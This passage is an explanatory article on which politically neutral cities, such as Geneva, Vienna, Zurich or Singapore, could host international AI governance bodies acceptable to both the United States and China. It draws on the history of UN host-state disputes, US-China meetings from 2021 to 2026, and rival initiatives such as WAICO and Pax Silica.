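# Politically neutral host cities for AI bodies acceptable to both the United States and China

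## Why the choice of host city matters to rival powers

Since the late 2010s, researchers and governments have proposed a number of international bodies to discuss, study or police artificial intelligence (AI). The country where such a body has its offices is its host state, and the city where it has its legal headquarters is its seat, though its research or inspections may take place elsewhere. Choosing a location is unusually difficult for an AI body. Most of the leading companies are in the United States or China, so a body that either country stays out of would miss much of the industry, and neither government has much reason to trust one based in the other's territory. The obvious solution is a third country. Geneva and Zurich in Switzerland, Vienna in Austria, and Singapore are plausible candidates, and they differ considerably in what they could offer. How much the location matters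 depends on what the body does.

### Four kinds of body

Of the AI bodies a city might host, a secretariat for talks needs the least from its host. It is a small office that arranges meetings, circulates drafts and keeps the record. It needs flights, interpreters, nearby embassies and a government that will admit every delegation.

A verification body checks whether states keep an agreement, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. His International AI Agency would first test new models, then develop safeguards and monitor states' compliance with them, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centers. He thinks this is feasible because training a frontier model takes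 huge, visible buildings full of scarce chips, so governance can focus on five to ten companies. He also describes sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is being used for an undeclared training run, but the auditor doesn't learn what the chip was computing.

Nearly all of an international AI agency's inspections would take place in American and Chinese data centers, wherever the agency had its headquarters. The headquarters would hold the records of who has how many chips, where they are, and which inspections found something unusual. A government deciding whether to join will want to know who else can read those records and who could stop an inspector at the airport. Access and trust matter most in choosing a host city, far more than a large local pool of AI researchers.

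A center that tests models needs the same trust, and it also needs access to the models. Companies would have to let outsiders run their newest systems, and perhaps copy them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, reports that some researchers worry copying could hurt the companies commercially and let models spread before anyone has tested them properly. The host would have to offer physical and computer security that both American and Chinese developers trust.

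An AI safety lab, whose own staff research how to make advanced AI safe, is the most demanding of the four. Chatham House says it would need data centers and high-performance computing to train and run AI models, privileged access to companies' best models and training data, steady funding, and researchers good enough to have other offers. Those researchers may not want to come, because a public lab would probably not control the most capable systems. Its staff would depend on what companies chose to share and would learn of new developments late. They would also be far from the companies whose risks they study, and Chatham House allows that the best safety research may happen beside cutting-edge development. A distant lab could instead study the internal mechanisms of models, which may not need the latest ones. It could also add computing capacity faster than it could build a particle accelerator,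 because it can buy computing capacity in modules, but only if it can get the chips.

So a city could suit a verification body very well and be a poor home for a lab.

### The "CERN for AI"

Most proposals for an international lab borrow the name of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European governments founded near Geneva in 1954. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the phrase "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, who raised the idea at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in 2017. According to Chatham House, Marcus argued that a shared institution could take safety research further than any one firm or nation could. The European Union's InvestAI public investment program and ICAIN, a Swiss-launched computing network, later used the label too. A 2019 Swiss proposal added the condition that the research hub be politically neutral.

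People use the phrase to mean different things. GCSP lists as open questions whether the money should go to training frontier models, socially useful applications or basic safety research, and whether the result would be one building, a network or just a fund. Whether the host city needs to be neutral depends on the answers. A European lab meant to catch up with American companies could be in Paris, because it needs no Chinese consent, but a lab meant to produce safety findings that both Washington and Beijing believe has to be somewhere both will send people.

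Some campaigners for a binding treaty think the idea is a distraction. They argue that the world lacks political will and enforcement, which more research will not supply. They also say a new lab would not change any company's incentives, and would trail the leaders by years if it tried to build its own models. They want governments to agree first on red lines (things no developer may do) and then create an agency to verify compliance, which they say is how nuclear and environmental treaties developed. The nuclear record does not fully fit that sequence, since the IAEA dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968.

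*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) accepts that plans for an international agency or a shared monopoly on advanced AI face the same obstacles that have long hindered the control of atomic energy. It argues that joint safety research might succeed even if those plans fail, and would make it more likely that whoever first deploys a superhuman system knows how to keep it under control. No state gains from a rival losing control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns.

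That answers the charge of uselessness, but it supports a joint lab less than it seems to. Rendall and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, research that one country does alone and then publishes also helps everyone. They give the example of the United States telling the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, which required no shared institute. If the campaigners are right, the choice of host city still matters, but for the verification agency rather than a joint lab.

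### What a host state can do

Officials have worried about host states for as long as international organizations have existed. In 1945 C. Wilfred Jenks, who worked for the International Labour Organization and later ran it, published a guide to choosing headquarters. *Location, Location, Location* (Johnson 2015) sorts Jenks's advice into three aims: the organization must be able to function, have stable surroundings, and be protected from its host.

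The legal protections on Jenks's list limit the powers a host would otherwise have over the organization. National courts should not hear suits against it, and police should not enter its premises or open its archives. The host should not tax its funds, censor it or spy on it, and staff and delegates should have immunity for what they do in their official capacity. Hosts do not always grant all of this. The 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States puts the headquarters district in New York under UN control, but unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, American federal, state and local law applies there and American courts have jurisdiction over what happens there. This rarely matters for a conference hall, but a court order to hand over evidence could be serious for a lab with a frontier model on its servers.

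Surveillance is harder to prevent by treaty, because a host can break a promise not to spy without anyone noticing. The organization depends on local telephone lines, electricity and cleaners, which the host could use to spy on it. A body holding inspection reports or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be a far more valuable target than most diplomatic offices.

Jenks warned that immunity does not stop a host from setting conditions on its support. A host can offer a building only if the organization hires a certain number of local people or pays for local infrastructure. Proximity also gives a host influence, which is why Jenks advised against any place where a great power dominates and, less firmly, against the capital of even a small state. Johnson gives the example of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which moved from Washington to Rome partly because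 its staff had tired of American meddling.

A host country's most direct leverage over an international organization is its control over who can enter and remain. It can refuse visas, withdraw permission to stay or, in the extreme, end the headquarters agreement and send the whole organization away. The threat alone may make officials careful. At an AI body, the people at risk would be Chinese or American engineers, depending on the host, and a lab would struggle to operate if it couldn't rely on its staff being let into the country.

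### Geneva, December 1988

The best-documented case of a host shutting someone out is the United States' exclusion of Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), from UN headquarters in late 1988. The PLO had been a UN observer since 1974, and Arafat wanted to open the General Assembly's debate on Palestine. Section 11 of the 1947 agreement on the headquarters bars the United States from impeding the travel of people with business there. Section 12 applies this "irrespective of the relations existing between the Governments" concerned, as quoted by the news agency Inter Press Service.

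Accounts differ on when Arafat applied for a visa. *U.N. General Assembly Meetings Held Outside New York* (Blum, 1989) dates the application to November 24, but the UN's Legal Counsel told the Committee on Relations with the Host Country that the Secretary-General had received the request on November 8 and passed it to the American mission the next day. Secretary of State George Shultz refused the visa on November 26, saying that PLO elements had engaged in terrorism against Americans, that Arafat was an accessory, and that the headquarters agreement let the United States keep out people who threatened its security.

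The committee met two days later, and the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988) records the argument. The American delegate said her country had turned away individuals since 1954 without objection from the UN. The Legal Counsel denied that the UN had ever acquiesced and said the agreement contained no security exception. The American statute that accepted the agreement did contain one, but it covered entry to American territory outside the headquarters district and its immediate vicinity, and Arafat had not asked to go beyond that area. The State Department had also not claimed that his presence at the UN would itself endanger the United States. The Soviet delegate spoke of a gross violation, and the Chinese delegate called the refusal a breach of the agreement, made for "so-called security reasons".

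On November 30 the UN General Assembly declared by 151 votes to 2, with Britain abstaining, that the United States had violated its legal obligations, and urged it to reverse the decision. The US government replied that it saw no basis for doing so. On December 2 the Assembly voted 154 to 2 to hold the Palestine debate at the UN's Geneva office from December 13 to 15. Only Israel joined the United States in voting against. China, the Soviet Union, Austria and Singapore all voted in favor. Switzerland had no vote because it was not yet a UN member.

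The move fit poorly with the Assembly's rules, which call for 120 days' notice when a member wants a regular session held away from New York. Blum, a former Israeli ambassador to the UN, reads the rules as requiring the whole session to move, which is hard to reconcile with three days abroad in mid-session. To allow the exception, the Assembly said it was acting "in the present compelling circumstances and without prejudice to normal practice". This was the first time it had met away from its permanent headquarters since moving there in 1952. The Los Angeles Times' *Arafat U.N. Talk Shifted to Geneva* (1988) reports that the Secretary-General put the extra cost at $440,700, including air fares for the 40 poorest member states, and expected to send 39 staff and 15 security agents from New York. According to Wilkie (1988), in *Arafat to Speak As UN Talks Shift to Geneva Today*, the program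 allotted unlimited time to Arafat, 30 minutes to Israel and 10 to the United States.

Washington disliked the criticism in the resolution, but its delegate said that the United States would attend a meeting in Geneva, so the Assembly kept its host country's participation when it moved. The move was also cheap and took only eleven days from vote to opening, because the UN already had an office in a neutral country and a debate needs little more than a hall. A secretariat for AI talks could move as quickly and cheaply, but a lab could not move its data center in eleven days, and its staff would have homes and children in school.

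The United States still uses visa refusals to limit who can attend UN meetings. In September 2026 it refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and other officials for the second year in a row (Lee, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*, Associated Press, 2026). The only Palestinian officials who could attend were members of the Palestinian mission to the UN, according to *UN chief 'deeply regrets' US visa refusal to Abbas for annual meeting* (Al-Monitor, 2026). The same month, Iranian state media reported that the United States had also refused visas to members of the Iranian president's delegation, including his communications team (*US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members*, Geo News, 2026).

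### Do hosts gain influence?

Refused visas are dramatic but fairly rare. Political scientists have been more interested in whether hosting brings less visible advantages, and some evidence suggests it does.

Johnson counted the headquarters of 334 intergovernmental organizations operating in 2000. About half were in just 17 states, and more than a quarter were in five states, all in Western Europe or North America. Of the 55 organizations with worldwide scope, 49 were in nine long-standing democracies, and France, Britain and the United States together had about half of the 55. These locations do not fit Jenks's advice to avoid great powers. Johnson's explanation is that states favor protection from the host in principle but would rather be the host, because hosting gives them informal access to the organization. However, the raw counts do not separate this motive from practical reasons,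 such as the good airports in Paris and London.

*Home turf* (2026), an article in the *Review of International Organizations*, examines how tightly 32 donor states tied their voluntary contributions to particular uses, across 255 international organizations between 1990 and 2020. Donors set looser terms for organizations with headquarters in their own country. The difference came mainly from money tied to a theme, and it grew over the period. The proposed explanation is that hosts can be less strict because being close by gives them informal influence and builds trust over time.

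The data measure funding terms. They do not show an organization changing a decision to please its host, and looser terms could even be good for the organization. Still, the pattern fits Jenks's concern about proximity, and it gives no particular reassurance about small neutral states, since the article identifies Switzerland, along with the United States, as one of its two extreme cases. A Chinese or American official reading it would conclude that the host of an AI body will have some influence over it, and that they should ask what that host would want.

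### Neutral country, neutral institution, acceptable place

"Neutral" can mean different things. Switzerland and Austria practice permanent neutrality, a legal commitment to stay out of wars between other states and join no military alliances. Singapore practices non-alignment, a policy of keeping good relations with rival powers without joining either side. This policy has no legal force, and a later government could drop it. Neither policy deals much with chips, export controls or research visas, the areas where an AI body would first come under pressure.

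An institution's neutrality can also depend on its rules for membership, votes, money and staff. Each member state has two delegates and one vote on CERN's governing council. Chatham House argues that this arrangement, together with CERN's legal immunities as an intergovernmental organization, gives it more protection from political pressure than any national lab has. But the same council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and CERN's neutral location did not prevent this. Belfield's International AI Agency has a similar difficulty because he imagines it growing out of cooperation among American allies, which Chinese officials would notice wherever the agency was based.

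Neutrality does not guarantee that a state will be chosen as host. When governments were choosing a home for the UN in 1945, Britain and France advised against any great power, which should have favored Geneva. But the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had met there, and it had expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland. *Europe or America*, a newspaper report from that December, describes an almost unspoken understanding among delegates that the Soviets had ruled Geneva out. New Zealand's delegate would have backed the city if everyone could have accepted it, and suggested turning the League's buildings and surrounding land into an international zone. The Soviet Union preferred the United States. Critics objected that this would add to one major power's influence. According to the United Nations' own account, supporters replied that this objection reflected old balance-of-power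 thinking, and that a headquarters in the United States would help secure the American public's support.

Moscow thus turned down a neutral country and accepted its main rival's largest city. A host for an AI body is therefore acceptable to both powers if neither the United States nor China refuses to join, or to send staff, because of the location. Either may still refuse for reasons that no choice of city can fix, such as the body's mandate or its other members. Because acceptability depends on how the two governments behave, a host's constitution is only indirect evidence of it. The places where American and Chinese officials have already been willing to meet are better evidence.

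## Where American and Chinese officials have met, 2021 to 2026

Senior American and Chinese officials have met in more than a dozen cities since 2021, including Geneva, Zurich, Vienna and Singapore. They have also met in London, Stockholm and Madrid, which nobody calls neutral, and in 2026 the two presidents have met only in each other's countries. The main meetings were these:

| Date | City | Who met | Host state | Main business |
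|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 6, 2021 | Zurich | Jake Sullivan, Yang Jiechi | Permanently neutral | Preparing a video summit |
| January 18, 2023 | Zurich | Janet Yellen, Liu He | Permanently neutral | The economy |
| May 10–11, 2023 | Vienna | Sullivan, Wang Yi | Permanently neutral, EU member | Ukraine, Taiwan, repairing relations |
| May 14, 2024 | Geneva | Senior officials below minister | Permanently neutral | First government talks on AI |
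| May 31, 2024 | Singapore | Lloyd Austin, Dong Jun | Non-aligned | Defense |
| May 10–11, 2025 | Geneva | Scott Bessent, He Lifeng | Permanently neutral | Tariff truce |
| June 9–10, 2025 | London | Bessent, He Lifeng | NATO member | Carrying out the truce |
| July 28–29, 2025 | Stockholm | Bessent, He Lifeng | NATO member | Extending the truce |
| September 14–15, 2025 | Madrid | Bessent, He Lifeng | NATO member | Trade, TikTok |
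| October 25–26, 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | Bessent, He Lifeng | Non-aligned | Preparing a leaders' deal |
| October 30, 2025 | Busan | Donald Trump, Xi Jinping | US ally | Trade |
| May 14–15, 2026 | Beijing | Trump, Xi | China | Trade; AI dialogue raised |
| September 20, 2026 | New York | Bessent, He Lifeng | United States | Trade, AI |
| Late September 2026 | Washington | Trump, Xi | United States | AI dialogue and incident channel agreed |
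| November 19, 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump, Xi | China | Trade, military AI |

### Talks in NATO capitals

In July 2024 NATO's leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war in Ukraine. A year later He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, negotiated with American officials in the capitals of three NATO members within about 14 weeks. One was Stockholm, even though Sweden had joined NATO in March 2024 after two centuries outside military alliances.

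Security talks are more delicate than trade talks, but they have also taken place outside neutral states. Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, met Yang, then China's top diplomat, in Rome in March 2022 and in Luxembourg that June. Italy and Luxembourg are both NATO members, and Ukraine and Taiwan were on the agenda. So China does not insist on a neutral state, even for a meeting about war.

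The choice of city often depended more on travel plans than on the host country's constitution. Liu was already in Switzerland for the World Economic Forum in Davos when he met Yellen, the US Treasury Secretary, who stopped in Zurich on her way to Africa. The defense ministers were both attending an annual security conference in Singapore, and the Kuala Lumpur talks took place beside a summit of Southeast Asian governments. The meetings show that neither side objected to these places, but not that either side preferred them.

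Neutral cities may be more useful when relations are bad. Sullivan and Yang chose Zurich for their first meeting in person since a public row in Anchorage in March 2021, and later met in Rome and Luxembourg. Sullivan and Wang met in Vienna three months after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and then in Malta and Bangkok. Bessent, Trump's Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng first met in Geneva, when American tariffs on Chinese goods stood at 145%, and later in the NATO capitals. The pattern is loose, because Wang and the US Secretary of State had a bad-tempered meeting in Munich, in a NATO country, two weeks after the balloon was shot down. Still, an AI body would have to keep operating through periods of bad relations.

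### The Geneva AI talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side.

Each government published its own account. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and that they wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides announced no agreement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

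The one concrete result of that period came in November 2024 at a Pacific summit in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both delegations had been willing to meet in Geneva, but an acceptable location was not enough to make either government want to return.

### AI at the 2026 summits

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The summit produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalize it.

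The dialogue began on September 20, when Bessent and He Lifeng met at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed. He had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks had thus moved from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

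Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which nearly match. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text does not use it. The difference in names hardly matters in itself, but it shows how two governments can leave the same meeting with different records. Keeping a single record is one of the few useful things a small permanent secretariat could do.

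The channel for incidents is the more practical of the two agreements. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He thinks it can work without strategic trust, because the two sides need only accept that they share some vulnerabilities. They would have to name contacts, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures, so that in the first hours of a crisis each could find out what had happened and whether the other side had intended it.

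Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which AI incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The arrangement also leaves out companies, which would probably be the first to know if one of their models escaped their control.

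### Where the November talks took place

Both governments planned to hold the next round in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Bessent told CNBC in September that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks, according to a Phoenix Television report, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On November 10 he still said the dialogue would move forward in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing AI models and to set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

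Chinese expectations were more specific. For *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, asked people close to the talks what the November dialogue should cover. The first task was to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The governments would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if one of them failed to report. The account also wanted AI discussed in a wider framework that included more countries.

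Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear whether their officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' meeting, which also covered trade and Iran, lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no separate session on AI. A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published five days later, still describes the dialogue as due in November.

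The best-publicized result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on his return that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. In the vaguer Chinese account, Xinhua reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. None of these accounts includes the definitions or reporting rules that the Chinese commentary had hoped for.

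### Unofficial dialogues

Researchers, former officials and company staff also hold their own talks, which diplomats call track II. They can try out ideas that officials are not ready to propose, though they cannot commit a government to anything. They kept meeting during the two years when the official AI talks had lapsed.

Some of these talks have taken place in Geneva. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts there twice in 2023. In mid-2026 R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a track II dialogue on AI and national security, discussed it with Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). They recorded the conversation on the sidelines of a UN conference on AI, security and ethics. Geneva has a modest advantage because UN meetings already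 bring the relevant people to the city, so a private meeting adds only a day to their trip.

Other unofficial groups have not needed neutral host cities. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western computer scientists, met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. In October 2026 experts met at Brookings in Washington to discuss how to run the new official dialogue, as China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports.

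These meetings are probably a better guide to an AI lab than the summits are, because professors and engineers usually travel on ordinary passports and need ordinary visas, as a lab's researchers would. Their meetings in Beijing, Shanghai and Washington suggest that at least some of them can manage a short visit to the other country, but not that they would take a job there and bring their families.

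### A meeting and a seat

The 2026 summits are fairly good evidence that leaders who want to talk do not need neutral ground. Hosting each other also had advantages that no third country could match, such as letting one leader reciprocate the other's hospitality. Ng reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, to return the welcome he had received in Washington.

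Part of this pattern, however, comes from the rotation of summit hosts. China chaired APEC in 2026 and the United States chaired the G20, the group of large economies, whose leaders meet in Miami in December. Two of the four Trump-Xi meetings planned for the year would therefore have been in China or the United States anyway. The Miami summit is at Trump's own golf club, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). South Korea chaired APEC in 2025, and the presidents met in Busan that year.

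Taking turns also makes it acceptable to meet in the other side's country, because the visiting side knows it will host next time. An organization with a permanent staff, however, cannot move to another country every few months.

The main objection to the 2026 evidence is that a meeting lasts only days, while a permanent body stays in its host city for decades and has to keep its records and staff within the host's reach. Visiting ministers have diplomatic immunity, bring their own interpreters and secure telephones, and take their papers home. He Lifeng was willing to negotiate in the headquarters of an American bank, but he would hardly have left a list of China's AI chips there.

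Relations can also change quickly. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, which offers little assurance for an institution meant to outlast them both. Twelve days before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. The summits still went ahead, but these actions would have made life difficult for a Chinese engineer working at an AI lab in California.

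This reply can be overstated. China has sent diplomats and staff to the UN in New York since 1971, and it belongs to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington, so it can accept institutions permanently based in the United States. But other governments chose those cities before Beijing had a say, and the institutions were too important to stay out of. Neither would be true of a new AI body, and China could decline to join.

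The United States and China have so far agreed to nothing that needs a host. Their dialogue can move between the two countries, and the incident channel needs only someone to answer at each end. The two governments also disagree about whether a global AI body should exist at all. China does not treat the bilateral arrangements as a substitute for a wider institution. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, the foreign ministry's spokesman answered that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

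## AI bodies led by one side: Shanghai, Washington and the safety-institute network

While holding intermittent talks with each other, the United States and China each built AI organizations with other countries. China is setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The US State Department runs a supply-chain group called Pax Silica. In 2024 the United States also convened a network of government institutes that test AI models, which China has not joined. The founders of these bodies did not look for a host that the other power would accept. The governments of Switzerland, Austria and Singapore have had to decide whether to join them, and their decisions are some evidence of how neutral each country is on AI. The bodies also help show whether the two powers object to an institution's location or to the institution itself.

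### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on July 16, 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not part of the UN, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

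Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI. The organization is meant to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help countries build expertise, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, support open-source development, and bring global rules closer to the work of the UN. Its functions do not include inspecting data centers or running a laboratory. WAICO would therefore be a secretariat that also does some of the work of a development agency, so its choice of Shanghai is little evidence of where a verification body could go.

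Most of the founders are in Asia and Africa. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts 12 Asian and 10 African countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry was citing 38 founding members. Magliveras thinks the promoters were not much concerned with Western states from the start.

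WAICO will not legally exist until three countries have ratified the agreement. China's legislature voted to ratify it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reports. Two more ratifications would establish the organization, even if the other 35 signatories took years to ratify.

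This low threshold could allow very few members to make decisions. Every member sits on WAICO's council, which first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough if only 26 attended and all of them voted. With only three members, the quorum would be two, and Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision (though the other member would have to abstain). If the United States joined, it would have no veto, and most of the other votes would belong to countries that China had recruited.

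The host may gain more influence through money than through its vote. The council charges members annual dues and can also accept contributions from companies, individuals and other governments, as long as these do not distort WAICO's purposes. Chinese companies could therefore pay for much of its work. In 1945, Jenks warned about this kind of influence from hosts that attach conditions to their support.

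### Washington's draft letter

The United States has responded by pressing other countries to stay out. On August 14 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI that June. According to the report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, the draft warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and said countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan, which has critical minerals that the United States wants, was the only country then known to have joined both groups.

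The draft does not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". China's embassy replied that politicizing trade and technology would hold back AI and serve nobody's interests. The State Department had still not sent the letter when The Next Web published *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The draft is better evidence of what some American officials want than of settled policy.

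### Pax Silica

Pax Silica covers the physical inputs to AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centers. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, lists the seven countries that signed the declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total reached 24 in June 2026, when ten countries joined at a Washington summit. ITIF puts the total at 25 by August.

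The declaration is not binding. The State Department coordinates the group from Washington, so the members have never had to negotiate over a headquarters. Tanner and colleagues describe plans for a system to certify the origin of chips and minerals so that shipments clear customs faster, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. The department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each. According to Reuters, the group's wider purpose is to move members toward joint projects and export controls and away from relying on adversaries for minerals, chips and AI models. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but records complaints that it is unfocused and centered on the United States, and that Canada and Mexico are oddly absent.

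The statement that the 35 governments signed in June is separate and even looser. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for light regulation, private investment and cooperation on supply chains. The signatories also say they will explore exporting "our AI stack" together, meaning the chips, networks and models that make up an AI system.

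In November 2026 a smaller group, the United States and nine partners, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). It was made public in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Chinese officials are likely to see it as aimed at them, because most American complaints about leaked chips and copied models concern China.

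### The safety-institute network and its Chinese counterpart

An AI safety institute is a national body, usually backed by a government, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The Biden administration brought several of them together in San Francisco in November 2024 to launch an international network. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. By then Britain and the United States had also dropped "Safety" from the names of their own institutes, which had become the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

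The network's main work is joint testing. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models, partly to learn why different testers get different results. Later exercises tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin, and examined whether AI agents would leak private data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Each institute runs the tests in its own country and compares its results with the others, so the network needs no headquarters or laboratory of its own.

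Access to unreleased models is still arranged nationally. Tanner and colleagues report that the American center agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had made earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are between American companies and their own government. An international testing center would have to persuade the same companies to give similar access to foreigners, some of them Chinese, which is a much bigger request.

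China announced a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, during the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. It has mostly represented Chinese AI safety work abroad and has no clear power to test companies' models. It gives foreign institutes a contact in China but is not a close equivalent of the British or American body.

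The network has no seat, so a disagreement over a city cannot explain China's absence. A Chinese institute could run the joint tests in Shanghai and send in its results. The United States built the network with partners it already trusted, and a neutral meeting place would not have changed whom it invited. The Chinese academy has since launched its own project for organizations worldwide to share methods of testing models. The launch took place in Geneva in July 2026, at a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency, so at least one leading Chinese institution found the city a convenient place to seek foreign partners.

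### Where the candidate hosts stand

None of the three candidate host states is known to have joined WAICO. They differ more in their ties to the other two bodies.

| Host state | WAICO | Pax Silica | Safety-institute network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No known signature | Not among the 24 signatories of June 2026 | Not a founding member |
| Austria | No known signature | Through the EU only | Through the EU only |
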